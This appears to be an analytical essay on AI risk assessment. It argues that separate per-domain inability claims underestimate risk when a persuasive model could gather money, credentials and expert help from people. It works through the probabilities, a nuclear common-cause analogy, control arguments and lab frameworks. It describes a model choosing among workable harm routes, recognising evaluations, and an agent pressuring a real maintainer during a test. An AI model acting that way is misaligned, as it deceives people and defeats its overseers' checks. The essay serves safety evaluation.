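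The factor of 330 depends heavily on the assumptions. The table varies two of them and keeps each resource's marginal probability at 0.1.

| Chance that the model is highly persuasive | Its chance of each resource if it is | Its chance of each resource if it isn't | Chance of all four | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.039 | 0.033 | 330 times |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.093 | 0.0042 | 42 times |
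| 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.0007 | 7 times |

Even a 1% chance that the model is highly persuasive makes the plan 42 times as likely as an estimate that assumes independence would give. The extent to which persuasive skill carries over from one resource to another matters more. If a highly persuasive model would still have only a 0.3 chance of getting each resource, the error shrinks to a factor of seven, which might not matter unless the estimate was already close to the threshold. There is little evidence on how well the skill carries over. A model that persuades survey participants to give it small gifts may fail to persuade an engineer who has had security training.

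The error from assuming independence also grows with the number of resources a plan needs. With the assumptions in the first row, a plan that needs two resources is about 5 times as likely as it would be under independence, and a plan that needs three is about 41 times as likely. A developer who finds that a plan needs another resource should therefore be less reassured than multiplying the probabilities would suggest. Under independence, a fourth resource makes the plan ten times less likely, but in this example it reduces the probability by only a fifth.

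A model can obtain all four resources without persuading someone to provide each one, because it can use some resources to buy others. Suppose it obtains money with probability 0.1 and, once it has money, obtains computing power and labour with probability 0.9 each. Suppose also that it obtains the credential independently with probability 0.1. It then only has to persuade a donor and whoever holds the credential, and its chance of obtaining all four is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0081. That is 81 times the chance if all four were independent with probability 0.1 each.

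### The most and least that dependence can do

An assessor who knows the marginal probabilities but nothing about how the resources depend on one another can still say something. The chance of obtaining all of them can't exceed the smallest marginal probability, because the model can't obtain all four more often than it obtains the hardest one. There is also a lower limit, which for n resources with probabilities p₁ to pₙ is

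p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative

If four resources each have a probability of 0.1, their joint probability is between 0 and 0.1. The lower limit is 0 because 0.4 − 3 is negative.

The upper limit applies when the model obtains all four resources or none, for example because one person controls them all. The lower limit applies when obtaining one resource rules out another, as could happen if a donor told the people who guard the credential about the model's request and they stopped answering its messages.

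The figure of 0.0001, which assumes independence, is almost at the bottom of this range. An assessor who uses it overestimates the risk by at most 0.0001 if the resources hinder one another, but may underestimate it a thousandfold if they help one another. Independence is therefore not a neutral starting point for an unsure assessor, at least where each requirement is unlikely.

A range from 0 to 0.1 is too wide to be of much use by itself. But without evidence about dependence, 0.1 is the lowest upper bound that follows from the four estimates, and the assessor needs an argument about the people and institutions involved to claim anything lower.

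### When the test withheld the resource

The multiplication error can occur even when all four marginal probabilities are accurate. A different error makes a marginal probability itself inaccurate, and a developer can make it with only one inability claim.

Suppose evaluators test a model on a harmful task without giving it a particular resource, and estimate that it would succeed with probability 0.01. With the resource, it would succeed with probability 0.3. If the model can persuade someone to supply the resource with probability 0.1, its true chance of success is

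0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.039

This is nearly four times the test's estimate. The evaluators measured the probability of success given that the model lacks the resource, but the developer reported it as the overall probability of success.

The size of this error depends on the gap between the two test results. If the resource raised the model's chance of success only from 0.01 to 0.012, the true figure would be 0.0102 and persuasion would make little difference. The UK AI Security Institute's DNA-design test, in which models struggled despite having specialist software, may be such a case. A resource-granted test measures the gap, but it doesn't help with the multiplication error, because it covers one task at a time and can't show whether the model would obtain several resources together.

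A developer can make both errors at once. Suppose a plan needs the model to succeed at a hacking task and a biology task, each with the probabilities above. The missing resource for each is money, and the same gift would pay for both.

- Multiplying the two test results gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.
- Correcting each result for persuasion but still assuming independence gives 0.039 × 0.039 ≈ 0.0015.
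- Allowing for the fact that the same money pays for both gives 0.1 × 0.3² + 0.9 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0091.

Here the plan is about 90 times as likely as the two tests suggested, with a factor of 15 from the withheld resource and a factor of 6 from the multiplication.

### Several separate routes to harm

In all of these examples, the model needs every step to succeed, which is more likely when a common cause links the steps. But developers usually make a separate inability claim for each kind of harm, and a catastrophe requires only one of those claims to be false.

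When any one of several routes is enough for catastrophe, the developer is better off if the routes tend to be open together. Suppose there are three such routes, each open with probability 0.05. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If a single shared cause opens all three or none, the chance is 5%. The chance is highest, at 15%, when no two routes are ever open together.

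Claims that fail together can therefore be better or worse than claims that fail separately. If each claim's probability of failing is fixed, a developer who only wants to minimize the chance of at least one failure should prefer claims that fail together. But in the 5% of cases where something goes wrong, a shared cause opens all three routes at once, and a government that could contain one attack might be unable to contain three.

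In practice the marginal probabilities are unlikely to stay fixed. If hacking and biology in the example are separate harms, either of which would be a catastrophe, the test results imply about a 2% chance that the model can do at least one of them. The true figure, including persuasion and the shared money, is 6.9%. It would be 7.6% if the two tasks were independent after the correction for persuasion. So dependence reduces the risk by less than one percentage point, while the tests understated it by about five because they withheld the resource.

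Each route may also require several resources. Suppose three separate plans each need four resources of their own, each with a probability of 0.1, and there is the same 0.08 chance that the model is highly persuasive. If the resources are independent, the chance that at least one plan obtains everything it needs is 0.0003. With persuasion as a common cause, it is 0.064, about 210 times higher. Because the plans tend to succeed together, this is lower than the 0.095 that would result if each plan still had a 0.033 chance of success but the plans were independent of one another. That reduction is small compared with the increase in each plan's chance of success, from 0.0001 to 0.033.

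The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues assumes that a set of individually acceptable risks doesn't add up to an unacceptable total. This assumption sits beside the top-level claim, in a part of the template they left for others to complete, and they expect developers to support it mainly with assessments by third parties, including governments. Adding the risks gives a partial check, because the chance that at least one listed harm occurs is never more than the sum of the separate chances, however the harms depend on each other. Three domains with risks just under 0.1% each could add up to nearly 0.3%, which would fail the threshold that each one passed.

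*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) rejects methods that add up individual failure probabilities, on the grounds that interactions between components, users and the environment matter too much. That goes a little too far for separate harms, where the sum is a safe upper limit if the individual probabilities are right. But when the tests left out a resource, interactions make those probabilities wrong. The two test results add up to 2%, well below the true figure of 6.9%.

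### A resource that persuasion can't supply

A single obstacle that persuasion can't remove can make most of this irrelevant to a particular plan. If the probability of getting one of the four resources stays at 0.001 whatever the model says to people, the plan's probability of success can't exceed 0.001, even if people provide the other three.

The actual probability would usually be lower. In the main example, the chance of obtaining the other three resources is about 0.041, and multiplying by 0.001 gives roughly 0.00004. That is still about 40 times the figure under independence, so the multiplication error remains, but it affects a much smaller number. A limit of 0.001 would only just satisfy the example threshold in Clymer and colleagues and would be far too high for the one in Buhl and colleagues.

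The condition "whatever the model says to people" is hard to meet. A company's screening of DNA orders may seem to meet it, but if a manager can approve exceptions, a persuasive model might talk the manager into one. Suppose a highly persuasive model would obtain an exception with probability 0.2. The chance of obtaining all four resources would then rise about 200-fold, from 0.00004 to 0.008. An assessor who relies on an obstacle like this needs to know who can override it.

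The obstacle also protects only against plans that need that resource. A model that can't get a dangerous DNA sequence may have another plan that doesn't involve DNA. To support an inability claim, the developer therefore needs a firm obstacle in each plan the red team listed and a reason to think the list is complete.

### Common-cause failure in nuclear engineering

Nuclear engineers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. A fault tree starts with a disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. If the disaster requires both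 a main pump and its backup to fail, the tree joins the two failures with an AND gate, and the analyst has to decide whether they are independent enough to multiply their probabilities.

Multiplying the pumps' failure probabilities is often a mistake, because a single cause can disable both. They may share a design fault, have been badly maintained by the same crew, or be reached by the same flood. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Safety assessments of nuclear plants have found that it is the main reason redundant systems become unavailable, ahead of separate faults that coincide.

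The beta-factor model is a simple way of including it. Let Q be the probability that any one component fails, and β (beta) the share of that probability that comes from a common cause. The rest, 1 − β, comes from faults that strike one component at a time. For n identical components,

P(all n fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

The term βQ is the chance that the common cause disables everything, and the remaining term is the chance that all n components fail separately.

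Suppose each of two pumps has a 0.001 chance of failing and β is 0.1. If their failures were independent, both would fail with probability 0.000001. The beta-factor model gives 0.0001 + 0.0009², or about 0.0001, which is a hundred times higher. Adding a third identical pump barely helps, because the common cause would disable it too. To lower the risk much further, engineers have to reduce β, for instance by buying the backup from another manufacturer, giving it a separate crew or putting it in a different room.

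In a chain of resources, the AI model obtaining a resource corresponds to a pump failing. With Q at 0.1, four resources and β at about a third, the formula gives 0.033, as in the main example. The fit isn't exact for other numbers of resources. For a plan that needs only two, the same β gives 0.037, while the main example gives 0.053. They differ because the beta-factor model assumes that the common cause always disables everything, whereas the highly persuasive AI model in the example still has a one in five chance of failing to get each resource. Nuclear engineers also have more detailed models, such as the alpha-factor model, which gives separate weights to two components failing together, three failing together, and so on.

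Engineers make backup pumps less likely to fail together by buying them from different manufacturers, and this remedy carries over fairly well to inability claims. A developer who points to a fifth resource that a person could hand over adds little protection, because a model that can persuade people to provide the other four could probably get that one too. A requirement that no conversation could satisfy is less likely to fail along with the others.

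*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also recounts a software experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers with similar training had made similar mistakes in the same difficult places. The paper also cites Nogueira and colleagues, who compared programs written by twelve AI models for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs gave less than half the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed.

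These results concern programs, so they don't show how a chemist's decision to help a model relates to a donor's. They apply more directly to the people who write the tests. If one red team designs the proxy tasks for every domain and doesn't think of persuasion, all of its inability claims will have the same gap. Different red teams might still share that gap if they learned the job in similar places.

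### A model can choose which weak point to try

Pumps fail without intending anything, and a model might plan. This is the most important place where the analogy breaks.

Suppose there are ten possible plans, each with an independent 1% chance of being workable. If one plan were picked at random, the probability of harm would be 1%. A model that can investigate all ten and pursue whichever one works has a 9.6% chance of causing harm (1 − 0.99¹⁰). An analyst who estimates the risk of a typical plan and ignores the model's ability to choose among plans will underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly ten.

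The model's ability to choose among plans also changes how variety affects safety. Nuclear engineers make backup pumps different from one another so that no single cause disables all of them, and variety among the requirements within one plan helps safety for the same reason. Variety among alternative plans gives the model more chances to succeed. If one shared cause decided whether all ten plans worked, choosing among them would not help the model, and the probability of success would still be 0.01.

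Failed attempts can have consequences for a model that they don't have for a pump. If the model has to try the ten plans to find out which one works, and half of its failed attempts lead the developer to shut it down, its chance of success falls from 9.6% to about 2%. But that reduction is part of a control argument, not an inability claim, and the developer would have to show that people notice failed attempts and respond.

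Engineers estimate β from years of operating records at many plants with similar equipment, and update it as records accumulate. No comparable records exist for persuasive models, and each new model may have a different β. Analysts also often treat the components in a group as identical, which is reasonable for two pumps from the same factory but not for resources as different as money and a power engineer's password.

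Jackson and colleagues argue that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify in advance how a system might fail, which suits a reactor better than a language model working in an open-ended environment. They see a similar problem in existing cybersecurity methods, which were designed for human attackers with fairly stable abilities and don't account for AI systems acting by themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes defence in depth, or stacking several protective layers, as helpful for managing AI risks but unlikely to be sufficient alone, because it focuses on preventing accidents and malfunctions.

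The beta-factor formula is useful for showing how a common cause affects a chain and explaining why a third pump adds so little. But it would be a mistake to apply a β value from a nuclear handbook to a model that asks people for things.

### Persuasion as one more link

A sceptic can object that persuasion makes a plan less likely to succeed. The model must be highly persuasive as well as obtain four resources, and each added requirement lowers the probability that all of them are met.

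The objection is right that the probabilities multiply, but the probability of obtaining each resource must be conditional on the model being highly persuasive. The probability that the model is highly persuasive and obtains all four resources is therefore 0.08 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.033, which is indeed lower than 0.08. A sceptic who used the resource probabilities without that condition would get 0.08 × 0.1⁴ = 0.000008, which is about 4,000 times too low.

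Balesni and colleagues correctly break down the risk from a model that covertly pursues its own goals. They multiply the probability that the model can scheme by the probability that it will scheme if it can, and then by the probability that it causes an unacceptable outcome if it does. They offer the formula to organise the reasoning, not as a calculation that anyone can yet perform.

Persuasion is often optional, because the model might also earn or steal the resource. Having an extra way to get something doesn't normally make it harder to get. The exception is when a clumsy request puts people on their guard, so that a later attempt to steal a password also fails.

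The sceptic is partly right, though, because persuasion has several steps. The model has to find the person, get a reply, earn trust and perhaps keep the person from mentioning it to a colleague. An assessor who puts the chance of persuasion at 0.8 must have allowed for all of these steps. A figure based on experiments with paid participants would be too high for strangers.

### What analysts' estimates already include

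Another objection is that experts' estimates probably already account for persuasion. An analyst who gives a model a 0.1 chance of obtaining money has presumably considered that it might ask for some, so adjusting the figure for persuasion would count it twice.

This answers the withheld-resource error well, provided the analyst's figure is an overall judgement and not a test result copied into a report. It doesn't answer the multiplication error. In the main example, all four marginal probabilities of 0.1 fully account for persuasion, and multiplying them still gives a result that is wrong by a factor of 330. Separate estimates, however careful, don't show whether the model would obtain the resources together.

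Some published estimates allow for dependence. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models of cyberattacks in which criminals or governments use AI. Each divides an attack into necessary steps and estimates how the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage change as AI improves. Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for one attack, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates at larger scale. The calculation assumes a form of independence between steps, but the estimates depend on AI's scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. A higher score raises the chances of several steps at once, so the risk models capture some of the dependence between them.

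Both benchmarks measure technical skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The estimates therefore account for one common cause, that a model good at hacking will be good at several steps of an attack. They include no equivalent score for persuasion. The experts may well have had persuasive emails in mind when they estimated how attackers first get into a network, and the results suggest that this stage, initial access, is one of the three where AI helps most. But if a new model were much more persuasive and no better at hacking, its benchmark scores would stay the same, and so would the estimated risk. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

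Adding persuasion to such a model is possible in principle. Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a conditional probability on each link, partly because simpler methods often treat variables as independent or only weakly related. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes an example network in which the risk of a cyberattack depends jointly on the model's capabilities, the attacker's resources and the target's weaknesses. An arrow from the model's capabilities to the attacker's resources would represent persuasion. Estimating the probabilities is harder, since experts find it difficult to give well-calibrated estimates even for simpler quantities.

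Developers already treat a model's abilities as correlated when this supports their case. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the easiest ways of causing harm, reasoning that a model that fails at those is unlikely to succeed at harder ones. Balesni and colleagues allow a developer to leave some capabilities untested if poor results on the existing tests strongly predict poor results on the missing ones. Both arguments are sensible, but a developer who relies on this correlation when a model fails needs a reason to ignore it when a model proves good at getting people to help.

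A reader can easily check whether an estimate includes this kind of dependence by asking the analyst how likely the model is to obtain the fourth resource, given that people have already handed over the other three. If the answer is still 0.1, the estimate assumes independence.

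## Ways to assess the claims together

Researchers who write about safety cases have identified where a developer has to combine separate claims, but they have mostly left the combining to others.

### Where published methods combine claims

Side-claim C1.X in the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues assumes that the developer's list of domains omits nothing important and that individually acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable total. The template treats C1.X as out of scope, so it gives no evidence for the hardest part of the argument.

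Goemans and colleagues suggest two established methods of hazard analysis that could support C1.X. In Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, engineers list the parts of a system and work out what happens if each one fails, usually one at a time. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, they look for unsafe interactions among parts that may all be working as designed. The second method seems better suited to persuasion. If a biologist at a registered laboratory places an order because a model persuaded them to, the supplier's check has worked as intended, so an engineer listing failures could easily miss the problem.

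The assumption about totals appears again within the cyber domain, where the template divides cyberattacks into combinations of attacker, method and target. Goemans and colleagues warn that, because of interaction effects, scores added up across sets of tasks may not reflect everything a model can do. They list this as a "defeater", a reason why the evidence might not support a claim. A developer could easily add another defeater to every domain's claim, which is that someone may give the model whatever it lacked in the test. This would not change any probability, but it would let a reviewer see that the claims share a weakness.

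Balesni and colleagues divide capability testing into four steps. Evaluators draw a graph of which capabilities depend on which others, choose tasks that measure them, run the tasks and turn each result into a probability, and combine these into a probability that the model has the dangerous capability. In practice, evaluators usually don't draw the graph or assign the probabilities. A developer who concludes that a model is incapable because it failed nine tasks out of ten has still combined the results, but in a way nobody else can check.

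The graph that Balesni and colleagues describe contains only capabilities, so even a carefully drawn one would leave out money and passwords unless someone added them.

### Granting resources in every test

The simplest remedy is to keep the claims separate and, in every test, give the model the resources it is assumed to lack. If it still fails, the result applies however the model might get those resources, including by theft or payment, so nobody has to estimate how persuasive it is.

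Granting one resource at a time would miss plans that need several. Five resources give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, too many to test for every task, so evaluators can start by granting all five. Extra resources rarely make a task harder, so a model that fails with all of them would probably fail with fewer. If the model succeeds, evaluators can remove resources one by one to find which it needed.

Some of these grants should be based on results from other domains. If a model does well on hacking tests, the people testing it for biological risks should assume it can get whatever logins such hacking would provide. They need to know the hacking results to do this.

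OpenAI already defines one of its thresholds in terms of granted resources. In September 2026 it designated its model Astra as Critical, its highest level for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Although this describes a capability, an inability claim would also be stronger if the developer tested the model with the right tools and access.

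Evaluators can fairly easily give a model money and computing power to see whether it then succeeds, but they can only imitate credentials and colleagues. This method also produces false alarms, because a model that succeeds after evaluators give it a million dollars and a login has not shown that it could obtain either. The developer learns that the claim depends on those resources, but not how likely the model is to get them. The method also misses any resource that evaluators didn't think to provide.

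### Claiming that the model can't persuade people

A developer could instead claim that nobody who holds a missing resource would give it to the model. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, the developer would use this claim to rebut the persuasion defeater in every domain. The diagram would then show which safety claims depend on the same evidence, so the developer would know which to reopen if that evidence proved wrong.

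Software could help keep track of this. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose a tool that would update a safety case after each round of design or testing and trace each risk to the controls and results that address it. A poor persuasion result could then trigger a review of every claim that relies on it. Lee and colleagues also want developers to build safety cases from reusable templates and argument patterns. Reuse saves work, but if a pattern overlooks persuasion, every safety case that uses it will have the same gap.

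The general claim that a model lacks persuasive ability is probably false. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI changed people's stated opinions more than elite debaters did, so a developer would need to claim something narrower. One possibility is that the model lacks what Balesni and colleagues call targeted high-stakes persuasion, the ability to get high-value individuals, such as military officials or people with access to critical infrastructure, to take extreme actions. They say that tests designed around human misuse typically leave this ability out.

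A model that cannot persuade high-value individuals to take extreme actions could still get many of the resources a plan needs. For example, a technician who runs a routine job for the model would not consider this an extreme action, and might not be a high-value individual. The developer therefore needs a persuasion threshold based on the particular resource and the people who hold it.

Eliciting a model's full ability to persuade is also a problem, because fine-tuning on demonstrations could mean training the model on successful deceptions and then testing it on human participants. A developer may reasonably refuse, but would then have less evidence that the model wasn't holding back. Even a well-supported claim that the model can't persuade people would not show that it can't get resources through theft or payment.

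### Persuasion as a shared parent in a graph

Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Persuasiveness can appear in such a network as a shared parent, which is one cause of several effects. Suppose a developer is assessing a model for one biological attack and one cyberattack, and assessors think there is a 0.1 chance that the model is highly persuasive. Being persuasive would make the model more likely to obtain money, which would help with the biological attack, and a credential, which would help with the cyberattack.

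| Effect | Its cause | Chance if the cause is present | Chance if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model obtains money | It is highly persuasive | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| The model obtains the credential | It is highly persuasive | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| The model could carry out the biological attack | It has obtained money | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| The model could carry out the cyberattack | It has obtained the credential | 0.2 | 0.01 |

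With these numbers, the model obtains money with probability 0.105 and the credential with probability 0.049. The chance that it could carry out each attack is

biological: 0.105 × 0.05 + 0.895 × 0.002 ≈ 0.0070

cyber: 0.049 × 0.2 + 0.951 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0193

The graph is most useful when new evidence arrives. Suppose evaluators run a persuasion test that a highly persuasive model would pass 90% of the time and any other model would pass 10% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is highly persuasive rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The chance of the biological attack rises to 0.0176 and that of the cyberattack to 0.049, each about two and a half times as high as before. If the model fails, both fall by about a third. These estimates change without anyone repeating a biology or hacking test. If the developer had assessed the two claims separately, the persuasion result would probably not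 have changed either of them.

The table also shows what evidence each number requires. The numbers in the bottom two rows come from tests that give the model a resource or withhold it, and those in the top two have to come from studies of people. A developer who has no evidence for one of the top rows has been assuming its value.

Assessors can also check whether their uncertainty about persuasion matters. If they were certain that the model was highly persuasive, its chances would be about 0.031 for the biological attack and 0.086 for the cyberattack. If the developer would accept those figures, it doesn't need to measure persuasiveness more precisely.

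Larger graphs quickly become hard to quantify, because an effect with k possible causes, each present or absent, needs 2ᵏ probabilities. A cyberattack that depended on five resources would need 32 probabilities, compared with two in the example, and experts would have to guess most of them.

A graph may also be incomplete. The example has no arrow from money to the credential, although a model with money might pay someone for access. Balesni and colleagues say there is no agreed procedure for ensuring that such a graph is complete. They also specify a graph without loops, but money can pay for outreach that brings in more money. To represent this, assessors would have to repeat the graph for each week or month, which requires more guesses.

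Goemans and colleagues suggest a simpler use of probabilities as future research. Their template treats each claim as true or false, and they propose giving each one a probability and using these to calculate the probability of the top-level claim. This would help only if the developer also considered how the claims depend on each other. If ten claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how they are related.

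### Exercises with people who have consented

Giving a model resources and using graphs both leave open whether real people would help it. Evaluators could test this with an end-to-end exercise inside an organisation that agrees to it. Staff would consent in advance to receiving requests from an AI at some point over several weeks. The model would try to obtain a harmless stand-in for the real resource, such as an account with no access to anything. Evaluators would explain the exercise to the participants afterwards. Many companies already test their staff with fake phishing emails, although often without asking each person first.

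A study that Google DeepMind (2026) described in March is a partial precedent. Researchers measured participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a comparison group without AI, an AI that was explicitly steering them, or an AI that was not. Afterwards they measured the participants' attitudes and behaviour and debriefed them. The study measured both efficacy (roughly, whether manipulation works) and propensity (roughly, how often the model attempts it), but only efficacy matters to an inability claim.

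An end-to-end exercise would also test the steps before and after the conversation. The model would have to reach the right person and get a reply, and the person might then mention the request to a colleague or need a manager's signature. If a developer's case relies on such checks, an exercise is one of the few ways to find out whether staff perform them.

The results can disprove an inability claim much more easily than they can support one. Suppose 60 members of staff take part and all refuse. When an event never occurs in n independent trials, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, so each person might still have a 5% chance of agreeing. If 200 people elsewhere held the same credential and each had an independent 5% chance, at least one would almost certainly agree. But if even one participant hands over the stand-in, the claim needs another defence.

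Consent may also change how people behave. Some participants will be more suspicious because they expect a test, and others may be less careful because they assume nothing in a study can do harm. The model may recognise the test too, since OpenAI's lowest tier for loss of control already describes a model that can recognise an evaluation if prompted. Evaluators must also keep the model from contacting anyone who has not agreed to take part. In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, the agent put pressure on a real maintainer of a public project.

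Because of these drawbacks, developers should probably start by giving the model money and computing power in every test, and by drawing a graph for the credentials and colleagues that evaluators can't realistically supply. They can then run exercises only for the links in the graph that would change the decision.

### How current frameworks treat persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, tracked persuasion as a separate category. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi quotes the Critical threshold for that category, which is content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests. Most assumptions about what people will refuse to give a model would fail at that level.

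OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The company says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it will handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. It explained, in a passage thezvi quotes, that persuasion risks do not meet the framework's criteria for severe harm. One supporter of the change told Fortune (2025) that persuasion is more amorphous than other risks and hard to test before deployment.

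thezvi finds OpenAI's explanation unconvincing, while agreeing that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion. The disagreement is mostly about whether persuasion is a severe harm in itself. OpenAI could be right that it isn't and still have a reason to test for it, because a model that talks an engineer out of a password contributes to a cyberattack, which OpenAI does track.

OpenAI brought manipulation back in another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California's and the European Union's rules. It defines harmful manipulation as strategic distortion of human behaviour, with influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation. The framework sets tiers of increasing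 risk for those three categories but not for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after deployment often addresses manipulation risks better than testing a model beforehand.

The top tier for loss of control might still cover a persuasive model, since it includes models that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". But that tier is for models that surpass the most expert humans on most complex projects. A much weaker model could obtain resources from people who willingly help and take no countermeasures.

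The Preparedness Framework is the more important document for OpenAI's decisions, since OpenAI describes it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI was still using the existing version to classify Astra.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) keeps the level but labels it exploratory. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in specified high-stakes contexts, making severe harm more likely. The framework classes this as a misuse risk, meaning that a human uses the model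 to manipulate others. It recommends only moderately strict security for such models, partly because harm from manipulation would develop slowly and society could defend itself. That reasoning may hold for propaganda, but it holds less well when a model persuades someone to reveal a password, which can happen in an afternoon.

Google DeepMind accepts the risk from a model that reaches none of its capability levels because the model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. When a model reaches a level, the framework's mitigations aim to make the risk acceptable relative to that level alone. However, the framework treats machine learning research as a cross-cutting risk factor that could contribute to severe harm through misuse, misalignment or wider effects on society. The same reasoning applies to persuasion, so the company could treat it as a cross-cutting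 factor too, without a new method.

Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but said the capability was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* is closer to a joint assessment, combining claims about covert capabilities, inclination and mitigation to reach a conclusion about misaligned models. A claim about what such models could obtain from people would fit among these.

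The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice specifies the same four risks as OpenAI's governance framework, including harmful manipulation. Companies that follow it must decide whether each risk is acceptable and whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. This is the closest any of these documents comes to requiring a joint assessment. A company that took the overall judgment seriously would have to consider how one risk changes another, but a company could arguably comply by reviewing four separate verdicts. OpenAI's governance framework and Google DeepMind's rules for accepting risk don't require anyone to assess interactions between risks.

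### The case for separate assessment

Separate claims make it clear who is responsible. When a virologist concludes that a model can't help with a known pathogen, everyone knows whom to ask about that judgement. If a committee concludes that the combined risk from biology, hacking and persuasion is acceptable, each member may have relied on another for the part that turns out to be wrong.

Separate thresholds also make it easier to know what to do next. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for each critical capability, and a model that crosses a cyber threshold needs safeguards against cyberattacks. A developer who has only a combined probability of 3% does not know whether to restrict the model's biology answers, its access to email or its release.

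Tests in a single domain are easier to run and repeat. A capture-the-flag exercise has a right answer, so evaluators can give it to every new model and compare the results over several years. Persuasion tests depend on participants, whose attitudes to AI change. The 2026 AI Village fundraisers were more capable than their predecessors but raised less money, partly because the public had lost interest.

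Joint assessments also give a developer more numbers to adjust. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks that a model does badly on. A developer under the same pressure could more easily lower a few guesses in a Bayesian network, and outsiders would struggle to show that the original guesses were better.

An assessor can also err in the other direction by assuming the worst about every input. Suppose four uncertain inputs each have a 10% chance of being worse than some high value, and the assessor sets all four at that value. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all of them are that bad is one in ten thousand. A common cause would make the combination more likely, but still not typical. If assessors always reason this way, every capable model will look unacceptable, and their assessments will stop distinguishing dangerous models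 from safe ones. Developers might then ignore the assessments or withhold useful models.

These are good reasons to keep specialists in charge of their own domains, but weaker reasons to let each specialist decide separately what a model can get from people. If the biology team assumes that nobody would give the model money while the cyber team assumes a budget of $100,000, at least one of them is wrong, even if both designed their tests carefully.

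OpenAI prefers to monitor for manipulation after deployment, but relying on monitoring can change the kind of claim a developer is making. Suppose a developer says its model can't make a biological weapon, but the main reason the model couldn't recruit a biologist is that the developer would see the conversation and stop it. The developer is then partly making what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, and shouldn't describe the claim as pure inability. The argument may be good, but it wouldn't protect anyone if criminals stole the model's weights and ran the model on their own servers. Monitoring is also better at finding an influence campaign spread over thousands of accounts than a single friendly conversation that looks like ordinary work.

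### When separate claims are enough

A developer doesn't need to assess the claims together if each one holds, with some margin for error, in a test that gives the model all the resources its plans need. In the worked graph, if the credential barely helped with the cyberattack, the cyber team could safely ignore the result of the persuasion test.

Separate claims can also be enough when the model can't reach anyone, as with the text classifier that Balesni and colleagues describe. They are also enough when every dangerous plan needs something that no individual has the authority to hand over. A developer that relies on either condition should reassess the claims if it gives the model an email account or a supplier starts allowing exceptions.

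A developer can also divide its total risk among the domains in advance. If it will accept a total probability of 0.1% and has four domains, it can limit each to 0.025%. Because the total can't exceed the sum of the four, this would support the part of C1.X about totals. The method works only if the four domains cover every source of risk and each figure includes what the model could obtain through persuasion.

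The specialist teams therefore need to share at least their assumptions about resources. One person could keep a list of the most money, computing power, access and expert help that a model might plausibly obtain, and every team could test against those limits. If new evidence about persuasion raised one of them, each team would check whether its claim still held. This would take much less work than building a full Bayesian network, and a reviewer would know who was responsible for the list.

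OpenAI's account of nuclear risk shows why the list should distinguish between resources. The company prioritises biological threats, partly because anyone trying to build a nuclear weapon faces physical barriers such as access to fissile material and specialised equipment. Governments guard fissile material closely, and probably no single employee could release enough for a weapon, so a nuclear assessment can reasonably treat it as unavailable. But a few hours in a university laboratory may require only one researcher's agreement, so an assessment that treats laboratory access as equally unavailable needs evidence that the researcher would refuse.
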